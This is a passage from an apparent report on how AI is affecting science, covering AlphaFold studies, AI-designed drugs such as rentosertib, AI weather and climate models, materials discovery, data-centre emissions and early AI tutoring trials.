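AlphaFold predicts in minutes or hours a protein structure that could take a laboratory years to determine. If the lack of structures had been holding biology back, research should have increased most on proteins whose structure was unknown. Hill and Stein tested this by comparing proteins that had no experimental structure with proteins that already had one, for which AlphaFold added little. They compared the two groups before and after July 2021, when DeepMind released the first predictions.

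Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the first. The count leaves out papers that only report a structure, so it captures work on what proteins do and how they contribute to disease. For example, a group led by the biochemist Andrea Pauli was trying to find out how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction suggested that a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, formed a complex with two others, and the group confirmed this by experiment. This is close to the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI.

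Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research. They counted tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, and saw no shift within three years towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so they could have missed a modest increase. Their explanation is that biologists have to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can use them as drug targets.

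Laboratories published experimental protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before. They increasingly used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their measurements, especially for proteins that had no similar solved structure. Hill and Stein suggest that experiments may also have continued because senior specialists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

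*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examines which protein structures laboratories chose to solve. For each of about 530,000 proteins, Mohnen and Gans measured how much of the chain AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins where AlphaFold predicts the whole chain with high confidence, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in new positions or bound to other molecules, but fewer that revealed a new type of fold. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will learn from data that will be richer about familiar proteins and may be thinner about unfamiliar ones.

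The total can be flat despite the 41% rise because the rise is relative to proteins for which AlphaFold gives no usable prediction. Laboratories could have moved their effort from those proteins to ones with usable predictions. Papers about neglected proteins could also have increased despite the lack of first structures, because a biologist who has a good prediction may not need an experimental structure.

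In a third, more favourable study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold 2 users submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, and these more often differed from known structures. Their publication rate was only 2.5% higher. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who used it saw no increase in such citations. *AI and science are colliding*, a later article for the Innovation Growth Lab, describes the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed".

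Google DeepMind supported the Innovation Growth Lab study, although the lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report. A bigger problem is that scientists decide for themselves whether to use AlphaFold. The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, but those who adopted the tool may still have been more ambitious or better funded. Mohnen and Gans's finding about novelty is somewhat more convincing because they follow proteins instead of the people who chose the tool. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the Innovation Growth Lab study as showing an increase of over 40% in "novel" experimental structures, but the 45–49% figure refers to all experimental structures.

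Together, the studies suggest that AlphaFold made one step of research much faster and noticeably benefited basic biology. In the speed-up formula, $s$ is very large but $p$ is small, at least for developing a new drug.

### Rentosertib, from target to patients

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease (Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 2025, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Existing drugs can slow it but don't reverse it.

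In its search for a better drug, Insilico Medicine first used an AI program that predicts which proteins contribute to a disease. The program identified TNIK, an enzyme that relays several of the signals that cause cells to produce scar tissue. The lead investigator of the later trials says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The company then used a generative AI program to propose molecules that would block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, one part of the resulting molecule forms hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid in TNIK, and a water-repelling part fills a deep pocket next to it.

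The result was rentosertib, an oral drug. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the molecule. It also reports animal experiments and a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people, which raised no serious safety concerns. Insilico combined a narrow predictor with a generative design tool, neither of which had to plan a project or run a laboratory.

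*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the 12-week phase 2a trial, the first in patients. The trial took place at 22 sites in China, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of 17 or 18. Three groups took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could continue their usual medicines.

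The trial mainly tested safety. Patients tolerated the drug fairly well, though some had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. The investigators also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

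That is a difference of almost 119 mL, and an increase is unusual in a disease that normally only gets worse. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at about 11 to 186 mL on the high dose and −116 to 76 mL on placebo. They overlap, so chance could account for a good part of the difference. The 60 mg group also did best of the three treated groups, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect. Some of the investigators were Insilico employees. According to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, the investigators asked for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

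The next trial is longer and larger but still confined to China. In *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), Insilico announced that 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, and 47 centres are taking part, as the Mexican newspaper Excélsior reports in *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

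Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose in September 2026, 15 months after the phase 2a results appeared. That gap was nearly as long as the whole search for the molecule. The leading investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". Rentosertib could therefore reach pharmacies around 2030 if it works.

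### Antibiotics that no chemist had drawn

Rentosertib shows that a design tool can produce a drug candidate quickly, but one candidate is little evidence of how good the designs are on average. An MIT project, described in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, provides better evidence. Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for new molecules against two bacteria that have become resistant to many existing drugs: *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, and *Staphylococcus aureus*, which includes the hospital germ MRSA.

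The team first trained neural networks on laboratory test results to predict whether a molecule would stop the bacteria from growing. Generative programs then proposed over 36 million molecules, and the networks scored them. For gonorrhoea, the programs had to build each molecule around a promising fragment. For *S. aureus*, they could combine atoms freely as long as the result was chemically plausible. The team discarded molecules that looked toxic to human cells or resembled known antibiotics, which bacteria may already resist.

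Chemists made 24 of the molecules, and seven killed or stopped the bacteria in the laboratory. Two did well enough to be tested in mice, where NG1 reduced a gonorrhoea infection and DN1 reduced an MRSA skin infection.

Seven out of 24 is a high success rate for molecules that nobody had made before, but the 24 had been strictly selected, and only partly by the networks' scores. For gonorrhoea, the team shortlisted about 80 molecules but could get only two of them made. Using a program to propose a million more overnight doesn't help much if chemists can't make them.

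Neither compound has been through human trials, and many antibiotics that cure mice fail in people.

### What counts as AI-discovered, and how often it works

Insilico calls its phase 3 trial the world's first for an innovative drug driven by generative AI. The claim depends on the word "generative", because Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib entered phase 3 in 2023, almost three years earlier. Zasocitinib's designers had used software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, and whether that makes the drug AI-discovered depends on how one defines the term.

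AI can also find new uses for existing drugs. In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI used an AI-assisted search of the medical literature to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The US drug regulator approved that use in 2022. If repurposed drugs count as AI-discovered treatments, such treatments have already reached patients. Far fewer treatments qualify if AI must have designed the molecule. Among drugs for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib may be the furthest along.

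The number of successes depends on which drugs count as AI-discovered. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, used a broad definition that included new targets, new molecules, vaccines and repurposed drugs. Of the 24 candidates that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded. Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, which tests for evidence that a drug works, 4 succeeded.

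The phase 1 result is well above the historical average of about 52%. This could mean that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates. It could also mean that companies started with low-risk choices, such as drugs that doctors already used or targets that other drugs had hit safely.

The phase 2 result of 4 out of 10 is above the historical 29%, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so it doesn't show whether AI picks better drugs. Companies also tend to publicise their successes and will be tempted to call a drug AI-discovered only once it has done well.

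### Faster discovery or fewer failures

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to Hill and Stein. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That is almost four times as fast as the upper end of the industry range.

Suppose that a drug takes 12 years in all and that preclinical work makes up 4 of them. If AI makes this work four times as fast, it takes 1 year, and the total is

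$$8 + \frac{4}{4} = 9 \text{ years}$$

Patients would get the drug three years earlier, which is a lot for people with a fatal lung disease. But making the laboratory stage four times faster makes the whole process only a third faster, and even instant discovery would leave 8 years. The calculation also overstates the saving, because choosing a candidate is only part of preclinical work, and the animal safety tests that follow take time too. If the comparison is with 2.5 years rather than 4, Insilico's method saves less than a year and a half.

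Now suppose that AI changes nothing about the speed but makes drugs fail less often. A candidate has to pass phase 1, phase 2, phase 3 and the regulator's review. Between 2011 and 2020, according to the industry association BIO, the success rates were about 52%, 29%, 58% and 91%. Multiplied together, they give

$$0.52 \times 0.29 \times 0.58 \times 0.91 \approx 0.08$$

so about 8% of the candidates that entered trials became approved drugs. If AI raised only the phase 2 rate, to the 40% that Jayatunga and colleagues counted, the product would be

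$$0.52 \times 0.40 \times 0.58 \times 0.91 \approx 0.11$$

A company would then need about 9 candidates for each approved drug instead of 13. Since trials are the most expensive part of development, this could well be worth more than saving three years at the start. The benefit is also much less certain, because the estimate is based on ten molecules.

The two effects can conflict. If AI makes drug candidates cheap to design, companies may send more of them into trials, including weaker ones. *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports that the inhaled version of Rentosertib was the 13th programme from Insilico's AI pipeline to get permission for human trials. Each of the 13 will be of little use to patients until researchers have recruited volunteers, treated them and waited for the results.

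### The remaining bottlenecks

The waiting is the hardest part to shorten, and for rentosertib it will take at least 52 weeks in phase 3 alone. A reliable early sign of success could make trials shorter, and rentosertib lowered some blood markers of scarring in its phase 2a trial. But before relying on such markers, regulators would need evidence that they predict how patients fare, which also takes long trials to collect.

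Disease biology is another obstacle, and better predictions of how molecules bind don't remove it. A molecule can block its target perfectly and still not help, because the target turns out not to matter much in patients. Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets for lung fibrosis had failed this way.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, says its current system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how drugs fit their targets. Nobody outside the company has replicated that result, and as of August 2026 no human had taken any of its drugs, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. The company has nearly everything a narrow prediction model can offer, but it still has to find out whether its targets matter in disease.

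Isomorphic Labs has also started combining its models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). This is some evidence that good predictors won't make agents unnecessary, or at least that companies will still want agents. An agent might find better targets by connecting results that no single team has read, which would raise the phase 2 success rate, but it could do little about the 52 weeks. The case for agents in drug development therefore depends mostly on whether they understand disease better than a predictor that people query, and no trial result has shown yet whether they do.

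Manufacturing is less of a bottleneck for pills than for other medicines. The inhaled version of rentosertib has to work with a device that delivers the right dose to the lungs, which Insilico describes as technically harder than a pill. The MIT team had trouble at an earlier stage, when it couldn't get most of the compounds on its gonorrhoea shortlist made in the small amounts needed for laboratory work.

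People then have to be able to get the drug. The two established medicines for lung fibrosis, nintedanib and pirfenidone, are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, and an interviewee in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* expects them to be hard to displace. Rentosertib will have to be clearly better, or at least a useful addition, before health services pay for it. Doctors hold back new antibiotics so that bacteria don't become resistant, which is sensible but leaves the manufacturer with few sales. No medicine spreads as quickly as AlphaFold's predictions, which reached biologists everywhere as soon as DeepMind put them online for free.

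## AI weather models and the search for climate materials

AI has gone further in weather forecasting than in most of science, partly because a forecast can be checked within days, while it takes years to find out whether an AI-designed medicine works. Climate projections and proposed new materials can't be checked as quickly. Nobody can yet compare a projection of the climate in 2080 with the outcome, and a material that looks good on a computer may be impossible to make.

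### Predicting the next state of the atmosphere

A conventional weather forecast is a physics simulation. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and estimate the present state of each box from observations. A supercomputer then solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, one small time step at a time. Scientists represent clouds and other processes smaller than a box with approximate formulas, which they tune by hand.

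A learned weather model is a neural network trained to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past states, and it contains none of these equations. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, counted 5,417 lines of code in GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, and 376,578 in an American physics model.

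AI weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining old observations with a physics model. The learned models therefore still depend a good deal on physics-based modeling.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, presented GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, which they trained on the weather from 1979 to 2018. Let $X^t$ be the state of the whole atmosphere at step $t$, given by more than 80 variables at points about 28 km apart. GenCast generates each state from the two before it. With 12 hours between steps, a 15-day forecast takes 30 of them, and the probability of a whole sequence is

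$$P(X^{1:30} \mid X^0, X^{-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{29} P(X^{t+1} \mid X^t, X^{t-1})$$

GenCast begins each step of a forecast with random noise, which it refines into a plausible weather map. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so meteorologists can generate an *ensemble*, or set, of fifty forecasts and count how many predict a storm on a particular coast. One GenCast forecast takes about 8 minutes on a single AI chip.

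Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, then the best in the world, on the weather of 2019. They used a standard score for probabilistic forecasts:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \leq z\}\right]^2 dz$$

For a temperature forecast, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $x$ is the actual temperature. The last term is 1 where $x \leq z$ and 0 elsewhere. A forecast that puts all its probability on the right value scores 0, and the score rises if the forecast is wrong or needlessly vague.

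GenCast scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The largest gains, of 10 to 30%, often came in the first three to five days. The 97.2% is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the combinations overlap. A model that predicts temperature well at one altitude will usually do so at the next. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of the main results because they didn't trust the rainfall data in ERA5. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) later trained a different model directly on satellite measurements of rain, and it also beat ECMWF's ensemble.

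### Daily use at the European Centre

ECMWF put its machine-learning model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble version followed in July. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble was up to 20% better than physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature, ran over ten times as fast and used about 1,000 times less energy. But its grid points were 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, so ECMWF runs both.

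The second version of AIFS went live in May 2026 with forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version's errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the physics system.

AIFS still needs the physics system to estimate the weather at the start of each forecast. When ECMWF prepared to change how that system makes its estimates, Clare and colleagues found that the new estimates increased the old AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%, so they had to train the new version on data from the changed system. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics modelling declines, so will the data, starting conditions and benchmarks that learned models depend on.

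These models are narrow predictors, like AlphaFold, and add nothing to agentic risk. They also avoid the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts that LawZero has to deal with, because predicting the weather doesn't change it.

### Record heat and stronger storms

Good average scores could hide poor forecasts on the rare days when weather kills people. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at every local record for heat, cold and wind in 2020. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. AI models usually beat ECMWF's physics forecast on ordinary days, but the physics forecast was better on the records at almost every lead time. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short.

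Two preprints from October 2026 dispute what this means. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise the squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. The record has a 16% chance of falling, but the best single forecast is still the average, 38 °C. Anyone who later examines only the days on which records fell will find this forecast too low every time.

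An ensemble can express the 16%, so it is a fairer test. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, ran that test for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9 to 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

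In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. The ensembles were ahead on heat and cold nearly throughout, and their advantage on heat grew the further temperatures exceeded the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts.

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often. The two teams mostly checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this choice alone can reverse the ranking of some models. Zhang's team suspected that AI ensembles would have the same limits as the single forecasts, according to Physics World (2026). For heat, the evidence so far is against this, though it comes from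 one year.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, then had it forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest. The model predicted ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but its forecasts for the strong storms barely exceeded the intensities it had trained on. It forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the output suggested a problem. A version trained without the same amount of randomly chosen data performed well, so the failure came from the missing storms.

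When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still partly forecast them there because it had trained on similar storms elsewhere. Training on examples from other regions may also explain why AI ensembles can handle local heat records, since a temperature that breaks the record in Leipzig is normal in Seville.

Newer models have become much better at predicting where cyclones go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still tended to underestimate their strongest winds. These results are consistent because a storm's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

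### Why a good forecaster may fail at climate

An AI weather model can learn about extreme heat in Leipzig from data on Seville, but it has no observations of a world four degrees warmer. The ERA5 data that developers use cover a little over forty years, during which the world warmed by about one degree. Carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together over that time, which makes it hard for a network to learn their separate effects.

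A weather forecast depends mostly on the current state of the atmosphere, which loses its predictive value after a few weeks. A climate projection estimates how averages and extremes will shift as greenhouse gases build up and oceans and ice respond. A model can therefore be excellent at forecasting weather without having learned the slow processes that matter for climate.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes an international comparison of AI weather and climate models, which have to reproduce the atmosphere from historical sea temperatures. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that the models leave out carbon dioxide because the organisers feared overfitting. Researchers test the models on a warmer world by raising the sea surface temperature by 2 or 4 °C everywhere.

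*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers raised the sea surface temperature by 4 °C in ACE2, a learned climate model trained only on past data. The air over the oceans warmed slightly, but the land cooled when it should have warmed.

Learned models also tend to drift back to the climate of their training data. *WIND* (2026) describes a way to hold a model in a warmer state during a simulation. To simulate the German flood storm of July 2021 with 2 °C of warming, the researchers added 14% more moisture to the air. The storm's peak intensity rose by 13.9%, close to the 14% that theory predicts, but this agreement mostly shows that the method keeps the added moisture in the air.

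NeuralGCM, a hybrid model developed by Kochkov and colleagues at Google, uses physics equations to calculate the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network to estimate the effects of clouds, radiation and rain within each vertical column. They trained the two parts together on forecasts of up to five days. When the model was given historical sea temperatures, 22 of 37 simulations stayed stable for 40 years, and all 22 reproduced the observed warming. In a one-year simulation, the model produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5.

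NeuralGCM is also very fast. One chip simulates 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours, while a detailed physics model simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Much of the difference comes from NeuralGCM's far coarser grid. Still, its speed makes it practical to simulate the thousands of years a climate scientist needs to estimate how often a once-in-500-years drought occurs.

Kochkov and colleagues ran the warmer-sea test on NeuralGCM as well. With 1 or 2 °C of warming, it showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect, but with 4 °C it failed to show them and the simulations drifted. Keeping the equations seems to help, but for now projections of a much warmer world have to come from physics models. Developers can train a network on the output of those models, which makes projections faster but also passes on the physics models' errors.

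### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon and have to guess when it has really begun. They usually rely on past experience and word of mouth, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative at the University of Chicago. If farmers sow after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings die and the farmers have to buy seed again.

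In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks in advance. The forecasts went out weekly in 13 states, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Artificial intelligence could dramatically improve weather forecasting*. The ministry worked with a University of Chicago team to select the forecast, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The university says the team tested several models and got the best results by combining NeuralGCM, ECMWF's AIFS and historical data, and that farmers received the forecasts by text message.

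*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how the researchers tested the models against a definition of the monsoon's onset that matters for planting, rather than using general weather scores. On years outside the training data, the models predicted the onset weeks ahead, though for regions rather than single villages. In the 2025 season, the forecasts also captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. This was useful to anyone about to sow, but a single season is little evidence of how often such forecasts will be right.

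There is much less evidence about what the farmers gained. In a telephone survey that the ministry later reported, between 31% and 52% of farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had changed their planting decisions. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure harvests or incomes. The best evidence that such forecasts change behaviour comes from an earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, which the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues reported in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who learned it would come earlier than expected spent more on seed and fertiliser. The trial used an older forecasting method, so it is stronger evidence for monsoon forecasts in general than for AI forecasts.

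*How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025) presents the programme as a success for NeuralGCM, which is a fair description of the forecasts. Any benefit to farmers comes mostly from wider use of the forecasts rather than from faster research. The programme also needed a ministry that had telephone numbers for 38 million farmers.

### Crystals on a computer and in a furnace

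Batteries, solar cells and carbon capture all depend on materials, and chemists have tried only a small fraction of the possible ones. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant and colleagues described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), searches for crystals that should be stable.

A crystal is stable, in this sense, if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. For example, a new crystal with an energy of −1.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom counts as stable if the best competing mixture has −1.48, because the crystal's energy is 0.02 eV lower. It stops counting as stable if somebody later finds another arrangement of the same atoms at −1.52.

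GNoME's developers generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, with an average error of about 0.011 eV per atom, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones. The developers then added the results to the training data and repeated the cycle. Over these rounds, the share of the network's selected candidate structures that passed the check rose from less than 6% to over 80%.

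Merchant and colleagues reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when the comparison also included the other new crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. The rest were predictions, and GNoME doesn't provide instructions for making them.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was supposed to close that gap. Szymanski and colleagues described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published the same day as the GNoME paper. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make a compound. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays, and another program inferred from the pattern what they had made. If the attempt failed, the system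 chose a new recipe. The team claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was often unreliable. They also found a problem with the predictions, which gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In materials made in a furnace, similar elements often share positions at random, so many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

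The standard calculation leaves out the effect of disorder, and a rough estimate shows why that matters. When two elements share a position equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by $kT \ln 2$ per shared position, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At 1,200 kelvin that is about 0.072 eV. If a fifth of the atoms sit on shared positions, the reduction is 0.014 eV per atom, nearly as much as the margin by which the crystal in the example was stable.

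Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but still maintained that the paper had shown what an autonomous laboratory can do. He has a point about the robots, which did make materials quickly, but that doesn't speed up discovery until the laboratory can identify what it has made. The A-Lab is also the most agentic system in this section, since it chooses its own next experiment, and a lack of autonomy didn't cause its problem.

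In a 2024 review of GNoME's list for *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Thousands of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them impractical for batteries.

Newer systems start from the property people want. Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues presented in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), generates crystals with requested properties, much as image generators produce pictures from a description. They asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and had one of the proposals made. It measured 169, which is quite close. But they repeated the A-Lab's mistake from two years earlier. Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*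 (2025) that chemists had known a disordered form of the compound since the 1970s and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

A battery project at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came closer to a useful result. In *Accelerating Computational Materials Discovery with Machine Learning and Cloud High-Performance Computing* (2024), Chen and colleagues narrowed 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that ions move through, to 18. They then made and tested a family of compounds that replace some of the lithium with sodium, which is much cheaper. They still have to show that a battery made with one of these compounds survives years of charging and that a factory can produce it at a reasonable price. Proposing crystals has always taken a small share of the development time, so even an enormous speed-up there shortens the whole process only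 a little.

### Electricity use and possible savings

AI also causes emissions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. It estimated that generating this electricity emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to 300 million by 2035 in its main scenario and 500 million if AI grows faster. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store e-mail and stream films. The industry has grown quickly since the IEA published them in April 2025.

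The same report estimates that existing AI applications, if companies adopted them widely, could cut emissions in 2035 by roughly 1.4 billion tonnes, or about 5% of energy-sector emissions. Most of this would come from running factories, vehicles, buildings and power grids more efficiently. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, gives a higher estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, food and cars alone.

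On the IEA's numbers, the world would have to achieve only about a fifth of the possible savings to make up for the data centres in the main scenario:

$$\frac{0.3}{1.4} \approx 0.21$$

With faster growth in AI, it would need 36%. The emissions are more certain than the savings. They will happen if companies build the data centres and run them partly on fossil fuels, as they are already doing. The savings require millions of firms to change how they work, and the IEA itself says nothing currently ensures this. People may also cancel out part of the savings, for example by driving more when driving gets cheaper.

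The IEA's estimate includes little from better weather models and new materials, because it covers only applications that already exist. They also account for little of AI's electricity use. Training GenCast took some computing power, but one chip can produce a forecast in a few minutes. A country that wanted to cut AI's electricity use could exempt this kind of research and still get almost all of the savings.

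Measured savings are small so far, and the figures often come from the companies themselves. DeepMind reported in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. In 2023, Google and American Airlines reported a trial on 70 flights, in which pilots used AI forecasts to avoid air where their planes would leave contrails, the white trails that trap heat. Satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails than on comparable flights, and the planes that changed altitude burned about 2% more fuel.

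## AI tutors and research on how people learn

Most of the evidence on AI in education is about tutoring, which extends the use of AI rather than speeding up research on how people learn. This evidence is still relevant here because much of it comes from randomised trials and because it includes a case in which a chatbot did harm despite having little ability to act on its own.

The tutors in these trials are mostly general language models that follow instructions on how to teach and can only exchange messages. Researchers usually give the result as an *effect size*, in standard deviations (SD):

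$$d = \frac{\text{mean score with AI} - \text{mean score without AI}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

An effect of 0.25 SD, which moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, is large for education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

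### Trials in which pupils learned more

Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students two topics in successive weeks (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Half the students studied the first topic at home with an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. Scores typically rose more than twice as much with the tutor, and most students needed less time. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the tutor had instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already "very, very well taught" (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course*, 2024), so the tutor was being compared with good teaching. But the students took each test straight after a single lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered a month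 later.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigerian secondary schools. The World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Edo State in which pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations (SD). The effect on the whole test was 0.31 SD, but that test also covered AI and digital skills, which pupils would pick up from using a chatbot. The control group had no after-school programme, so some of the gain may come from the extra hours of English.

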